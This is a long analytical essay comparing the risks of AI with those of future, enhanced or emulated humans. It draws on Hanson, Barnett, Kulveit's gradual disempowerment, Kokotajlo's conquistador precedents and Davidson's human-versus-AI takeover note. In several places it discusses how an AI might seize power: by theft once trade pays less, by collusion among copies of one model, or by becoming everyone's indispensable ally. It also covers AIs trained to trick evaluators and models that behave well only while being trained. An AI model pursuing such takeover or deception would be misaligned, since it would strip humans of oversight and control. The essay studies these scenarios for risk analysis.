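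*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry (2026)* replies to Hanson and to Salib and Goldstein that such rights keep the peace only while an AI gains more from trade than from theft. Suppose an AI earns 10 a year by trading with humans and could gain 100 by taking everything they own. If it values each year's income 5% less than the previous year's, all its future trade is worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200, so it keeps trading. If humans become less useful and trade earns it only 2 a year, its future trade is worth 40, which is less than the 100 it could take, so it does better to steal.

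The paper also considers the hope that growth will make humans cheap to support. It accepts that humans lose nothing if an AI can get what it wants without touching anything they have, but says this doesn't hold if the AI wants their land, energy or materials. It also grants that laws would protect humans if they still bound AIs after humans had lost all their leverage. Hanson's best candidate is a law that AIs need for dealing with one another.

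### Would AIs take the same side?

Talk of the stronger side assumes that AIs would all be on one side. Matthew Barnett rejects this assumption in his comment on Carlsmith's essay, where he compares AIs with clever people who never band together. He concludes that we shouldn't treat many copies of a model as a single agent, and that an AI trained to catch deception in other AIs has no automatic reason to join them against us. He also concludes that a violent plot is hard to organise, because every recruit might report it. If each person approached has a 1% chance of going to the police, a plotter who approaches 500 people has only a 0.7% chance of staying undetected.

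Someone replied that Barnett was assuming many of the AIs would be reliably on our side, and that without them even a disunited set of AIs might look much the same to us as a united one. A commenter on *Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* adds that European colonisers took land from native peoples while fighting one another. The commenter also expects humans to be poor allies for any group of AIs, because AIs will gain power rapidly and humans won't, so humans will eventually be more of a burden than a help.

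Copying causes a different problem for Barnett's argument, which works best when potential plotters decide independently. Suppose a plot needs 500 of a country's 1,000 officials, and each official has a 1% chance of being willing to join. If they decide independently, about ten will be willing on average, and the chance of finding 500 is so small that writing it as a decimal would take about 700 zeros. If the officials are instead 1,000 copies of one AI model, with a 1% chance of a flaw that makes every copy willing, the average is still ten, but the chance of finding 500 is 1%.

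Using several models can help, but only if there are enough of them. The table assumes that each model has a separate 1% chance of the flaw:

| Who fills the 1,000 posts | Chance that at least 500 are willing |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people deciding independently | effectively zero |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 1% |
| 500 copies of each of two models | 2% |
| 250 copies of each of four models | 0.06% |
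| 100 copies of each of ten models | about 1 in 40 million |

Having two suppliers is worse than having one here, because either model alone could supply enough plotters. Having ten suppliers is far better if the models' flaws are independent. That is doubtful for language models, because they learn from much the same writing and give much more uniform answers about their values than people do.

Copies that share a flaw would still have to act together to carry out a plot, and Barnett is right that this takes more than being similar. But it would be easier for them than for human strangers, because a copy can judge whether another copy would report it by considering what it would do itself. On the other hand, copying makes good behaviour uniform. If the model lacks the flaw, which in this example is 99% likely, none of the 1,000 copies would be willing to plot, whereas the human officials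 would almost certainly include a few who were. A government of copies might have less everyday corruption than a human one but a greater risk of complete betrayal.

### Unwilling or unable?

If humans are restrained mostly by their own limited ambition, an AI that had learned to imitate them might be safe even with great power. In an online exchange with Vasco Grilo, Barnett disputed an argument that such an AI would not take total control of humanity, because no human ever has, so doing it would be a poor imitation. Barnett objected that no human has ever been *able* to do it. He said we therefore have no data on what people would do with the opportunity, and he was sure that some would use it to rule everyone else.

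Grilo thought that very few people would want the means to kill everyone. Someone who received $10 million would have little reason to take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion, because each extra dollar adds less to a person's happiness. People who like power also tend to like praise, which they could not get if everyone else were dead. Barnett agreed that most people would not want human extinction, and that an AI with humanlike tastes would probably avoid very large risks. But he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent, provided they could keep it and spend it.

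Grilo and Barnett were partly discussing different choices. Grilo's lottery winner has to gamble to get more, while Barnett's only has to accept it. Many people would refuse the gamble and take the gift, so human caution is weak evidence about what happens when power becomes easy and safe to seize. Barnett still thinks AIs that imitate humans are probably safe, because he doubts that imitation would give them godlike powers. Grilo also relies on limits to AI power, since he expects many such AIs, none of which suddenly gains overwhelming abilities.

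Grilo and Barnett also disagreed about whether a stronger generation is a danger. Grilo said that nobody would call people born after 1960 a great risk to people born earlier, though the younger group controls a growing share of the world's resources. Barnett replied that the young can vote to cut medical spending or tax accumulated wealth, and he thinks this has happened many times. The old suffered real losses in these cases, though no revolution or crime was involved.

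### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could also lose their influence while every AI obeyed the law. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. States and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't run without people, though this is less visible.

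In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms pay workers because they need them, and the workers spend the money on things they want. States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that traces public education and wider political rights partly to this need. Even a dictator needs people to staff his secret police. Governments that can do without their citizens' taxes, as in some countries that live on oil revenue, tend to listen to their citizens less.

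AI could remove this dependence gradually, through a series of sensible decisions. A tax office might replace its clerks with AI systems because the systems make fewer mistakes. The police, the courts and the largest employers might do the same for equally good reasons, and those who declined to automate would lose business or influence to those who did. Citizens could then no longer put pressure on the government by striking or refusing to carry out its orders. This could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked, nobody seized power and AI abilities never jumped suddenly.

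Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of influence, in which people may be richer than ever, from an absolute one. For example, humans and AIs might both earn 10% a year on their wealth, but humans spend part of their earnings and keep 6%, while the AIs reinvest everything. After 50 years the humans would be 18 times richer, but the ratio of their wealth to the AIs' would have fallen to 16% of its starting value. Hanson also foresees something like this. He adds that AIs in key positions may use their powers for their own benefit when owners can't see what they are doing, as human managers do. But he sees little reason to object if AIs gain their position under the same rules that now decide which humans run things.

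In the absolute case, people can no longer afford to live. AIs might outbid them for land and energy, and firms might stop making things that only humans need. Hanson himself notes in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to cover their keep. Unlike horses, people can own shares, and he thinks modest savings and secure property rights would be enough to support their descendants. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that those rights would stay secure once the state no longer needed its citizens. If the state instead paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, people would depend entirely on that same state.

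Early prosperity would not show that things were going well. In one model presented by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do all of them.

### Would more capable humans have the same effect?

More capable humans could also disempower some people. If genetic engineering produced a minority who were better at all skilled work, everyone else would lose bargaining power, and a government that could staff its army and offices from that minority would have less reason to listen to the rest. To that extent, gradual disempowerment is a concern about any capable newcomers, as Hanson would expect.

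Less able people can keep jobs alongside brilliant ones because brilliant people are scarce and their days have only 24 hours. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't operate. A company, however, can run another copy of an AI whenever the copy earns more than it costs. Once that cost falls below what a person needs to live on, no wage is both low enough to compete with the AI and high enough to support the person. Enhanced humans would also still buy food, houses and medicine, so the economy would keep producing what human bodies need. And the officials and soldiers of an enhanced state would be people, many of them with unenhanced parents and cousins.

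Ems are much more like AIs in this respect, because anyone with enough computers could copy them. Hanson suggests that ems may long remain cheaper than other AIs for many important tasks, and that this should calm people who, like him, regard ems as human. It might reassure them about who inherits the future, but it would not help biological humans whose governments and employers no longer needed them.

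### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse and that they neglect loops that would slow the process. People react to what they think is coming. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise, vote, strike or fight long before it does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the *expectation* of extremely advanced AI.

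This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They argue that firms will use their growing wealth to push politics and culture towards automation, and that a country which holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. They also say people can still intervene, and propose measures such as human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, since it includes possible major social conflict.

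*How to Count AIs* is more optimistic. It argues that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and can use that power to share out the gains. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but they fear that politicians will rely on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out the laws. A vote has force when officials obey the winner, and at present those officials are people who would struggle to govern a country that refused to cooperate.

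The process may also begin before AIs can replace anyone. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AIs. Suppose the people in those teams let the AI shape their judgements and actions in ways that don't fit their own values, and the teams still win because they are faster. Important work will then reflect what people care about less and less, even while humans are nominally doing it. Resistance would be most effective at that stage, because a strike can still stop the work.

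## Would humans who gained power as suddenly be as dangerous?

An AI that becomes powerful within a year looks more dangerous than a human generation that takes decades to grow up, but that comparison can't show whether the danger comes from the AI itself or from how suddenly it gained power. A fairer comparison is with humans who also gained a great advantage quickly. The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best-known historical example. Other cases are still hypothetical, such as copied brains running on computers, people with enhanced intelligence, and a human who uses AI to seize power.

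### A few hundred Spaniards

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 AI Impacts essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three conquests. In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 people and fell in August 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro led 168 soldiers into the even larger Inca empire, promised its emperor peace, and took him hostage when they met. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies who had more cannon than he did.

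Kokotajlo cited the conquerors, who had no godlike technology, to answer people who thought an AI starting out in one laboratory would need it to take over the world. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk by Kokotajlo, adds that their guns took two minutes to reload and that they mostly fought with swords. They also knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo concluded that a small group with somewhat better technology and shrewder diplomacy can occasionally conquer a large region within a few years.

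Matthew Barnett, among others, objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed their emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that even if it had killed 90% of the population, the survivors would still have outnumbered the Spaniards by about a thousand to one. Barnett replied that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its ability to give orders and carry them out. Kokotajlo then limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories of the period.

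Scholars disagree about this too. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls smallpox the pivotal factor in Cortés's victory, but many of the deaths in Mexico came too late to explain it. In *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002) put the toll at 5 to 8 million for the smallpox epidemic of 1519–20 and a further 7 to 17 million for epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576. They think the later epidemics were native fevers that drought made worse. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that the population of the Americas fell by 75% to 95%. It reports an intense debate about how much of this decline was due to disease and how much to war, killing, famine and forced movement.

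Historians have a more basic objection, that the Spaniards did not win alone. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and considers it misleading even to ask how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires. According to Oxford University Press's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, Spaniards made up less than 1% of the army that besieged the city. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, who shared the Aztecs' language, and many were subjects of the empire. About a thousand Spaniards were present when the city surrendered. They were far from controlling Mexico, and the wars went on for another 26 years.

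Kokotajlo covers much of this in his talk. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle, and he puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. Cortés's reliance on allies weakens the essay as evidence that 500 people can overpower millions, but it suggests that a newcomer could also gain power by becoming the most useful ally of everyone who resents the current rulers. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers are the real rulers.

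### What the Mexica understood

The historian Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that there is little evidence that the Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire, seriously believed Cortés was a returning god. The popular story blames their defeat on that belief, and so on ignorance, but she says the full story took shape only decades later. In her account, they noticed the gap in technology at once and responded intelligently. But they had no steel, horses or ocean-going ships, and could not have acquired them in two years.

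The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, fought the Spaniards briefly before becoming their most important allies. Cortés wrote that he had burned more than ten of their villages. Townsend thinks they saw that they couldn't protect their families from such raids and couldn't risk having a second powerful enemy. So they may have understood their position well and still had no better choice.

Ignorance did matter at particular moments. The Inca emperor probably would not have met Pizarro as he did if he had expected an ambush. Kokotajlo suggests that the Spaniards were better at such encounters because they had more practice. But the Incas learned, and Dyck reports that they later captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. If contact had begun with a century of occasional trade, they might have had their own cavalry and guns by the time anyone tried to conquer them.

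The conquests therefore support the view that a sudden advantage is dangerous in human hands, although Spain had taken centuries to develop its ships and weapons, and only their arrival in the Americas was sudden. The danger to the weaker side depends on how long it has to adjust after it first meets the advantage, so a technology developed slowly in secret can be as sudden for that side as one invented overnight.

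Being human did not make the conquerors safe either. They had the same kind of brain as the people they enslaved, and both societies had cities, priests, nobles and wars of expansion. But the conquerors needed those people alive. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk points out that the Spaniards ruled through local elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. A conqueror that could do without human workers wouldn't have that reason to keep people alive.

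### Copied minds

Emulations separate speed from ignorance more cleanly, because people can understand an emulation at first and then lose that understanding because it runs so fast. Suppose engineers copy Maria's brain. On the first day, her sister can predict what the emulation will do about as well as she can predict Maria. But in *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. If the sister goes away for a week, the emulation will live another 19 years, perhaps mostly among its own copies. She will then know it about as well as she would know a relative who emigrated two decades ago.

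*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as very powerful and disconnected from humanity. But it considers such a mind mostly aligned, and argues that the risk is worth taking to avoid a superhuman AI, which it predicts would wipe out humanity. It objects to the research because partial knowledge of how brains work would help AI developers long before anyone could copy a whole person. It also warns against using machine learning to fill in whatever the brain scans miss. The result might behave like a human for 30 seconds at a time but gradually become something else, in which case Maria's sister would be wrong about it from early on and might not notice.

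The timing of the technology may matter as much as the character of the people copied. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, since slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and the first em runs at a tenth of human speed. It would take almost seven years to reach human speed and another 20 to become a thousand times faster. But if scientists learned to scan brains only after computers had become that fast, the first em could start at a thousand times human speed.

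Eckersley and Sandberg also think, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains *before* neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more ems at the start. Presumably this would make it harder for any one em to dominate the rest. If so, understanding how a mind works can increase the danger when it lets a few people get ahead, even though understanding what the mind wants makes it easier to guard against.

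They link much of the remaining risk to computer security. If owners can protect their machines, an ambitious em has to pay for every copy it makes of itself. If computing time is easy to steal, the em could copy itself without anyone's consent, and emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries. A kind person would be less likely to abuse this than a cruel one, but anyone who stole a copy of the kind person could try to alter it.

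Saad (2025) calls progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain modest and says they may not be feasible for decades. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon says a world with emulations would not be a stable end state, though emulation may help people build safe AI.

The example can still help you find out what you fear. If you would trust an em of your kindest friend with powers you would refuse to an equally fast AI, you are worried about the AI's aims or about how little you know of them. If you would refuse both, at least part of your worry is about speed and power.

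### Cleverer people with the same morals

People with improved brains would be less strange than ems, since they would have human bodies and live at human speed. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu nevertheless argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) that making people cleverer without making them morally better could be disastrous. It is easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good. As science advances, more people become able to make weapons that kill on a huge scale, and a few who want to use them are enough to cause a disaster. Drugs or genetic changes that raised intelligence would speed this up without making anyone kinder. Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted research into how to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, including by biological means.

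Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus if they knew how to make one. If 1,000 people have the skill, the chance that at least one of them would release one is about 0.1%. If enhancement gives the skill to 10 million people, at least one of them almost certainly would, even though people are no more malicious than before.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), the philosopher John Harris replied that thinking better is one of the main ways people become better. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs that reasoning and education can correct. He also feared that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away people's freedom to choose between right and wrong.

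Harris may well be right about the average person, but Persson and Savulescu's argument depends on exceptions. If enhancement halved the share of would-be mass murderers, 10 million skilled people would still include about five. Better reasoning makes a sadist more effective unless it also makes him care about his victims. Harris's argument is stronger if clever people can develop vaccines and detect plots faster than clever criminals can attack.

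The main danger would come from these humans' capability, and our ignorance would play only a small part. We understand human motives well enough to expect that a few people would want to kill many others, but we can't tell in advance which people they are. Speed matters because abilities could improve faster than morals and institutions. If parents selected embryos for intelligence, the first such children would take about twenty years to grow up, and governments could use that time to control dangerous materials. A pill that raised intelligence within a week would leave governments very little time.

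### A human ruler or an AI ruler?

The closest comparison is between a human and an AI that suddenly gain the same power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks whether it would be worse for an AI to take over the world or for a person to do so using AI. He calls his answer a rough research note and isn't very confident in it.

Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life still sometimes rewards it. Society tries to punish bad behaviour but can't read people's thoughts or watch them all the time. AI developers can monitor a model far more closely, and they use much of its training to reward honesty and kindness. He finds today's models more patient, honest and selfless than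 people.

Davidson doubts that this can simply continue. Developers may increasingly reward very capable AIs for tricking people into overrating the AIs' work. Future training will also consist largely of tasks that a computer marks automatically, such as writing software. Such training could produce an AI that wants constant progress, wastes nothing and hates running out of time. If that AI ruled the world, it might use the future for something that humans would find almost worthless. Davidson expects AIs trained to counsel people to be kinder than those trained for logistics. He suggests training programming AIs in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how the AIs treat them.

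Average AIs and average humans don't take over the world, so we need to compare the AIs that would with the humans who would. A takeover by an AI would suggest that its developers had failed to give it the values they intended. We also know less about the values of future AIs than about those of humans, who mostly want familiar things such as friendship, games and love. So even if AIs are better on average, their values may vary more, and the worst AIs may be worse than the worst humans.

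Consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose we could score how good a human's or an AI's values are, and each group's scores followed a bell curve. Suppose also that humans average 0 with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, that AIs average 0.5 with a spread of 2, and that anyone who scores below −2 would seize power given the chance. The last row of the table shows what happens if human values vary as much as AI values.

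| | Average score | Spread | Share who would seize power | Average score of those who would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| AIs | 0.5 | 2 | 10.6% | −3.0 |
| Humans who vary more | 0 | 2 | 15.9% | −3.1 |

With the first set of numbers for humans, the AIs are better on average but more likely to seize power, and those that seize it are worse than the humans who would. If humans vary as much as AIs, humans become slightly more likely to seize power, and those who do are slightly worse than the AIs that would. The conclusion depends heavily on how much each group varies, which nobody has measured for future AIs.

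Davidson himself thinks the cut-off is in the wrong place. Whether someone seizes power may depend more on their respect for rules, and for other people's freedom and property, than on how good their aims are. A person with excellent aims might take over the world to achieve them. If so, an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that it had bad values.

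The same bell curves can show how much this matters. Suppose 2.3% of each group respect rules so little that they would seize power. If respect for rules were unrelated to good values, the humans who seized power would average 0 on values and the AIs 0.5, so the AIs would make better rulers. If the correlation were about 0.2, the two groups would have the same average. At a correlation of 0.5, the humans would average −1.2 and the AIs −1.9, so the AIs would make worse rulers.

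But the correlation may be higher in humans. Davidson expects a would-be human dictator to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, a readiness to manipulate people, and a lack of empathy. These traits make people break rules and treat others badly. If the correlation were 0.6 in humans and 0.3 in AIs, the humans who seized power would average −1.4 and the AIs that did so would average −0.9.

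A single score also doesn't distinguish waste from cruelty. An AI that cared only about paperclips would ruin the future without wanting anyone to suffer, whereas a human might torture people out of revenge or for pleasure. Someone who thinks a world of suffering is far worse than an empty one has good reason to fear the human more. But Davidson notes that people often do harm to get something. A dictator who already had everything might have less reason to mistreat anyone.

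He adds that an AI able to take over would have to be extremely competent, so it would be less likely to make catastrophic mistakes, for instance when dealing with threats. A human who followed AI advice could avoid those mistakes too. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

### Objections from readers

Commenters on the forum LessWrong challenged nearly every step of the argument in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One read the same arguments and concluded that a human takeover would probably be the better outcome.

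Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson would be right only if it were easy to give AIs good values. He expected it to become harder as developers relied more on rewarding results. Davidson asked whether this would make an AI takeover worse or only more likely, and Hubinger said both. Another commenter argued that if alignment is hard, very capable AIs will have bad goals whether or not they seize power. They will behave well in training whatever their goals, because good behaviour earns rewards. If so, the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence of how an AI would behave if it could rule.

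Davidson said that AIs would care about things humans can understand, because the world divides naturally into concepts that both would learn. A reader objected that trained systems often learn something their makers did not intend. For example, one system learned to recognise the rulers in medical photographs instead of the tumours. But a ruler is also a human concept, as the reader more or less conceded when pressed. The example shows that an AI may learn the wrong goal, but not that the goal will be alien.

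The same reader thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction because, as Grilo also argued, dictators want living people to admire them. Someone replied that a Hitler who could replace anyone at will might have killed more than 95% of humanity, and that AI companions might satisfy a dictator's wish for admirers. The reader still saw a great difference between tyranny and extinction, because tyranny can end.

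Others agreed that human rule would be easier to recover from, because a human dictator can die, change his mind or have better heirs. But a dictator with advanced AI could ask it how to become immortal and stay in power, and it might well find a way. This is a strong objection to relying on the dictator dying of old age, but a weaker one to hoping he will change his mind, at least while he remains human enough to listen to anyone.

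Commenters also argued about whether Claude is really nice. One compared it to a narcissist who seems charming but doesn't care about you, or to an alien who behaves well because we would kill it otherwise. Someone replied that if an AI plays a role in every relevant situation, it makes little sense to say it is something else underneath. But those situations include having just taken over the world, and nobody has been able to observe an AI in that one.

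Finally, a commenter found humans more frightening than AIs at any given level of power, but expected AIs to reach much higher levels, because a human needs many willing helpers to dominate everyone else. In Davidson's scenario, AI has replaced those helpers, which is why his comparison bears on Hanson's claim. Once a human can gain power as fast as an AI and without other people's consent, informed people disagree about which would be worse, though not because they think the human would be safe.

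### Speed and understanding

The table below sorts the cases by how fast the newcomers gain power and how well other people understand their aims. It assumes that the newcomers can do far more than everyone else and that laws or rivals restrain them only weakly. The best human evidence is about newcomers who gained power fast. There is no good historical test of people who slowly became far more powerful than everyone around them while their aims remained poorly understood, because others usually have time to get to know people who gain power slowly.

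| | Power gained slowly | Power gained fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Aims well understood** | People enhanced over several generations. Others can foresee most conflicts and change the rules in time. | A new em of a well-known person, or a known politician with obedient AI. Others may see the danger but have no time to act. |
| **Aims poorly understood** | Descendants who redesign their minds over centuries. Others can learn about them and correct some mistakes. | The Spaniards when they first arrived, an em after years of fast running, or a powerful new AI. Others may misjudge the danger and have no time to recover. |

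## Is fearing AI more than future humans a bias?

Informed people disagree about whether a human or an AI would be the worse ruler, yet people who worry about AI generally fear it far more than they fear future humans. Hanson thinks this extra fear comes mainly from partiality, or favouring one's own group because it is one's own. If he is right, people would fear AIs more than future humans even if AIs were no more dangerous.

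### Hanson's diagnosis

In 2023 Hanson heard a rumour that specialists and superforecasters had discussed AI, nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon emissions at length, and that their views had moved closer together on every topic except AI. He had also noticed that people talked past each other about AI, so he arranged conversations with sixteen of them, including Grace, Aaronson and Mowshowitz.

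In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson's best single explanation for what he heard is that people differ in how strongly they side with humans against AIs. People who favour their own race, sex or country tend to think worse of outsiders' abilities and motives, and to believe that each group shares a fixed nature. He sees the same pattern in people who side with humans. They expect human values to change slowly, mostly for good reasons, and never to lose some essential core. They think goodwill keeps the peace among humans, whereas he thinks law and competition do. They expect AIs to be alien, selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together, and many doubt that AIs would feel anything.

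Hanson argues that it would be puzzling for people to hold all these opinions together unless partiality caused them. He accepts that people can also side against AIs because they have noticed real differences. He adds that he is on the autism spectrum, which may make him more tolerant of strange ways of thinking than most people.

### Fertile factions

Hanson's *Fertile Factions* offers an evolutionary explanation for this partiality. He calls a faction "fertile" if its members carry more of your genes or memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another) than other people do. Religions, nations, professions and even hobbies are fertile in this sense, so people who favour them can gain an evolutionary advantage.

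Favouring your own generation over later ones is different, because your genes and memes will be just as common in the later ones. The same goes for people on Earth who want to stop anyone from settling in space. Suppose your nation is 1% of the 10 billion people on Earth, and settlers eventually number 90 billion. If your nation is also 1% of the settlers, its share of humanity stays the same. If it is only 0.5% of them, its share falls to 0.55%, but its numbers still rise from 100 million to 550 million. Evolution would favour opposition to settlement only in people whose own group would fare very badly from it.

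Hanson's next example is mirror life, whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Some parents might want mirror children, despite having to make special food for them, because ordinary germs couldn't live on them. Other people might try to ban such children, but a ban would give most of those people no evolutionary advantage.

He thinks opposition to artificial minds is the same kind of mistake. He counts AIs as our descendants, unless people keep them permanently enslaved, because they could hold our ideas, laugh, be loyal, and join our religions and professions. He suggests that we evolved to favour particular fertile factions and then generalised this to favouring whoever resembles us. He compares this to sex, which evolution favoured because it produces children but which people also enjoy when it can't.

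Unlike Hanson's other examples, AIs would not inherit human genetic information. Space settlers would carry human genes, and mirror children would presumably carry the same information in reversed molecules. Judged by genes alone, the human side is about as fertile as a faction can be. Hanson's argument therefore depends on memes, and a reader of his post objects that artificial minds might be so alien that they would end our memes. Language models make this less likely than it once seemed, since they learn from human writing, but they could contain human ideas without being guided by them.

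### Does the origin of a preference discredit it?

Even if Hanson is right about where the preference comes from, people may still be entitled to it. Couples who use contraception follow an instinct beyond its evolved purpose, and so do parents who adopt a stranger's child. Few of us think either group is making a mistake. Hanson asks readers whether they really want to promote infertile factions, and they can reasonably answer that they do.

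The origin of a feeling matters more when the feeling is used as evidence about the world. Suppose a man feels certain that a foreigner stole his wallet, but would have felt just as certain no matter who took it. His certainty is not evidence about who the thief was. If people would dread AIs no matter how safe they were, their dread is also no evidence that AIs are dangerous, and they need other reasons to think so. The speed of AI progress and the ease of copying software are such reasons, because anyone can check them without feeling dread.

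Hanson also points out that philosophers distrust moral intuitions that favour one's own group. This is fair, but his side relies on an instinct too. Parental affection presumably evolved because children carry their parents' genes. Anyone who warms to AIs because Hanson calls them descendants may be stretching that affection as far as other people stretch their loyalty to humans.

### What a cluster of opinions shows

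Opinions can go together because one of them supports the others. Suppose one buyer believes that a house's roof leaks, its wiring is dangerous and its cellar floods, while another believes that all three are fine. They may disagree about all three only because they disagree about whether the seller's survey is honest. Similarly, someone who thinks that training won't give AIs human values has a reason to expect them to be alien, to deceive us and to be willing to join forces against us.

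This doesn't explain everything on Hanson's list. Opinions about how AIs will behave have no obvious connection with opinions about whether reason changed human values in the past. But a person who has already decided that AI is the greater danger may look for reasons to think worse of AIs and better of humans. That would be a bias, but it could begin with any belief about AI and needn't begin with loyalty to humans.

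Hanson's own opinions also form a cluster. He expects early AIs to be quite like us, human values to change enormously, and law to restrain both AIs and future humans. If such a cluster is a sign of bias in his opponents, his critics can accuse him of a bias towards change.

A better test would measure people's partiality separately, such as by their attitudes to foreigners and animals, and see whether it predicted fear of AI among people who made the same forecasts. Hanson quotes a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults in which 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, with no meaningful difference between supporters of different parties. American parties disagree sharply about immigration, so if a general suspicion of outsiders caused the fear, we might expect their supporters to differ here too. This is only weak evidence against partiality as the cause, because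 loyalty to humans may have little to do with loyalty to a country.

### What podcast guests disagree about

If the two sides simply wanted different things, this should show in their arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for such differences in nearly 500 long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, dated April 2018 to March 2026. They had two language models separately break down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and premises, and a third model combine the results. The models also filled in premises that guests had relied on without stating them, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions, and evaluations, which judge something to be good or bad.

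On existential risk, the models compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, pairing only conclusions from different speakers. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The models then looked for the roots of each disagreement, meaning the points of dispute that didn't depend on any others. If every kind of premise were equally contentious, the two columns of this table would be about the same:

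| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluations | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests mostly disagreed about what AI will do and why. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

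The method can also detect disagreements about values. Eugenia Kuyda argues that AI companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her figures, but they disagree about whether comfort from a machine is as good as comfort from a person. Across the debate about AI and human relationships, value judgments made up a third of the points of dispute, including points that depended on other disputed points. But the sample was small, and value judgments' share of the disputes was not significantly higher than their share of the premises.

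These results count against the simplest charge of bias, that worried people object to AIs whatever AIs do. They are weaker evidence against Hanson, who thinks partiality distorts people's beliefs, because Koçak and colleagues analyse the reasons people give and make no claim about why they give them. A guest who expected AIs to turn on us because he disliked them would appear in the table as having a different forecast. If nearly every guest preferred humans, that preference would not appear as a disagreement.

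Two doctoral students checked the guests' arguments extracted for 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. They did not check how the models classified the disagreements between guests. The guests of one podcast also can't represent the public, whose fear of change worries Hanson most.

Still, the results suggest that when two people disagree about a forecast, looking for evidence that would settle it is more useful than accusing people of bias. They can do this whatever led them to their views.

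### Are AIs our descendants?

Suppose AIs never killed, robbed or deceived anybody, but humans slowly dwindled and AIs took their place. Hanson sees no strong reason to mind this more than we would mind if most of our descendants lived in space. He describes building AI as an expansion into "mind-space" and expects AIs to inherit much from us. He thinks that if aliens also built AIs, ours would differ from theirs about as much as we differ from the aliens' biological ancestors.

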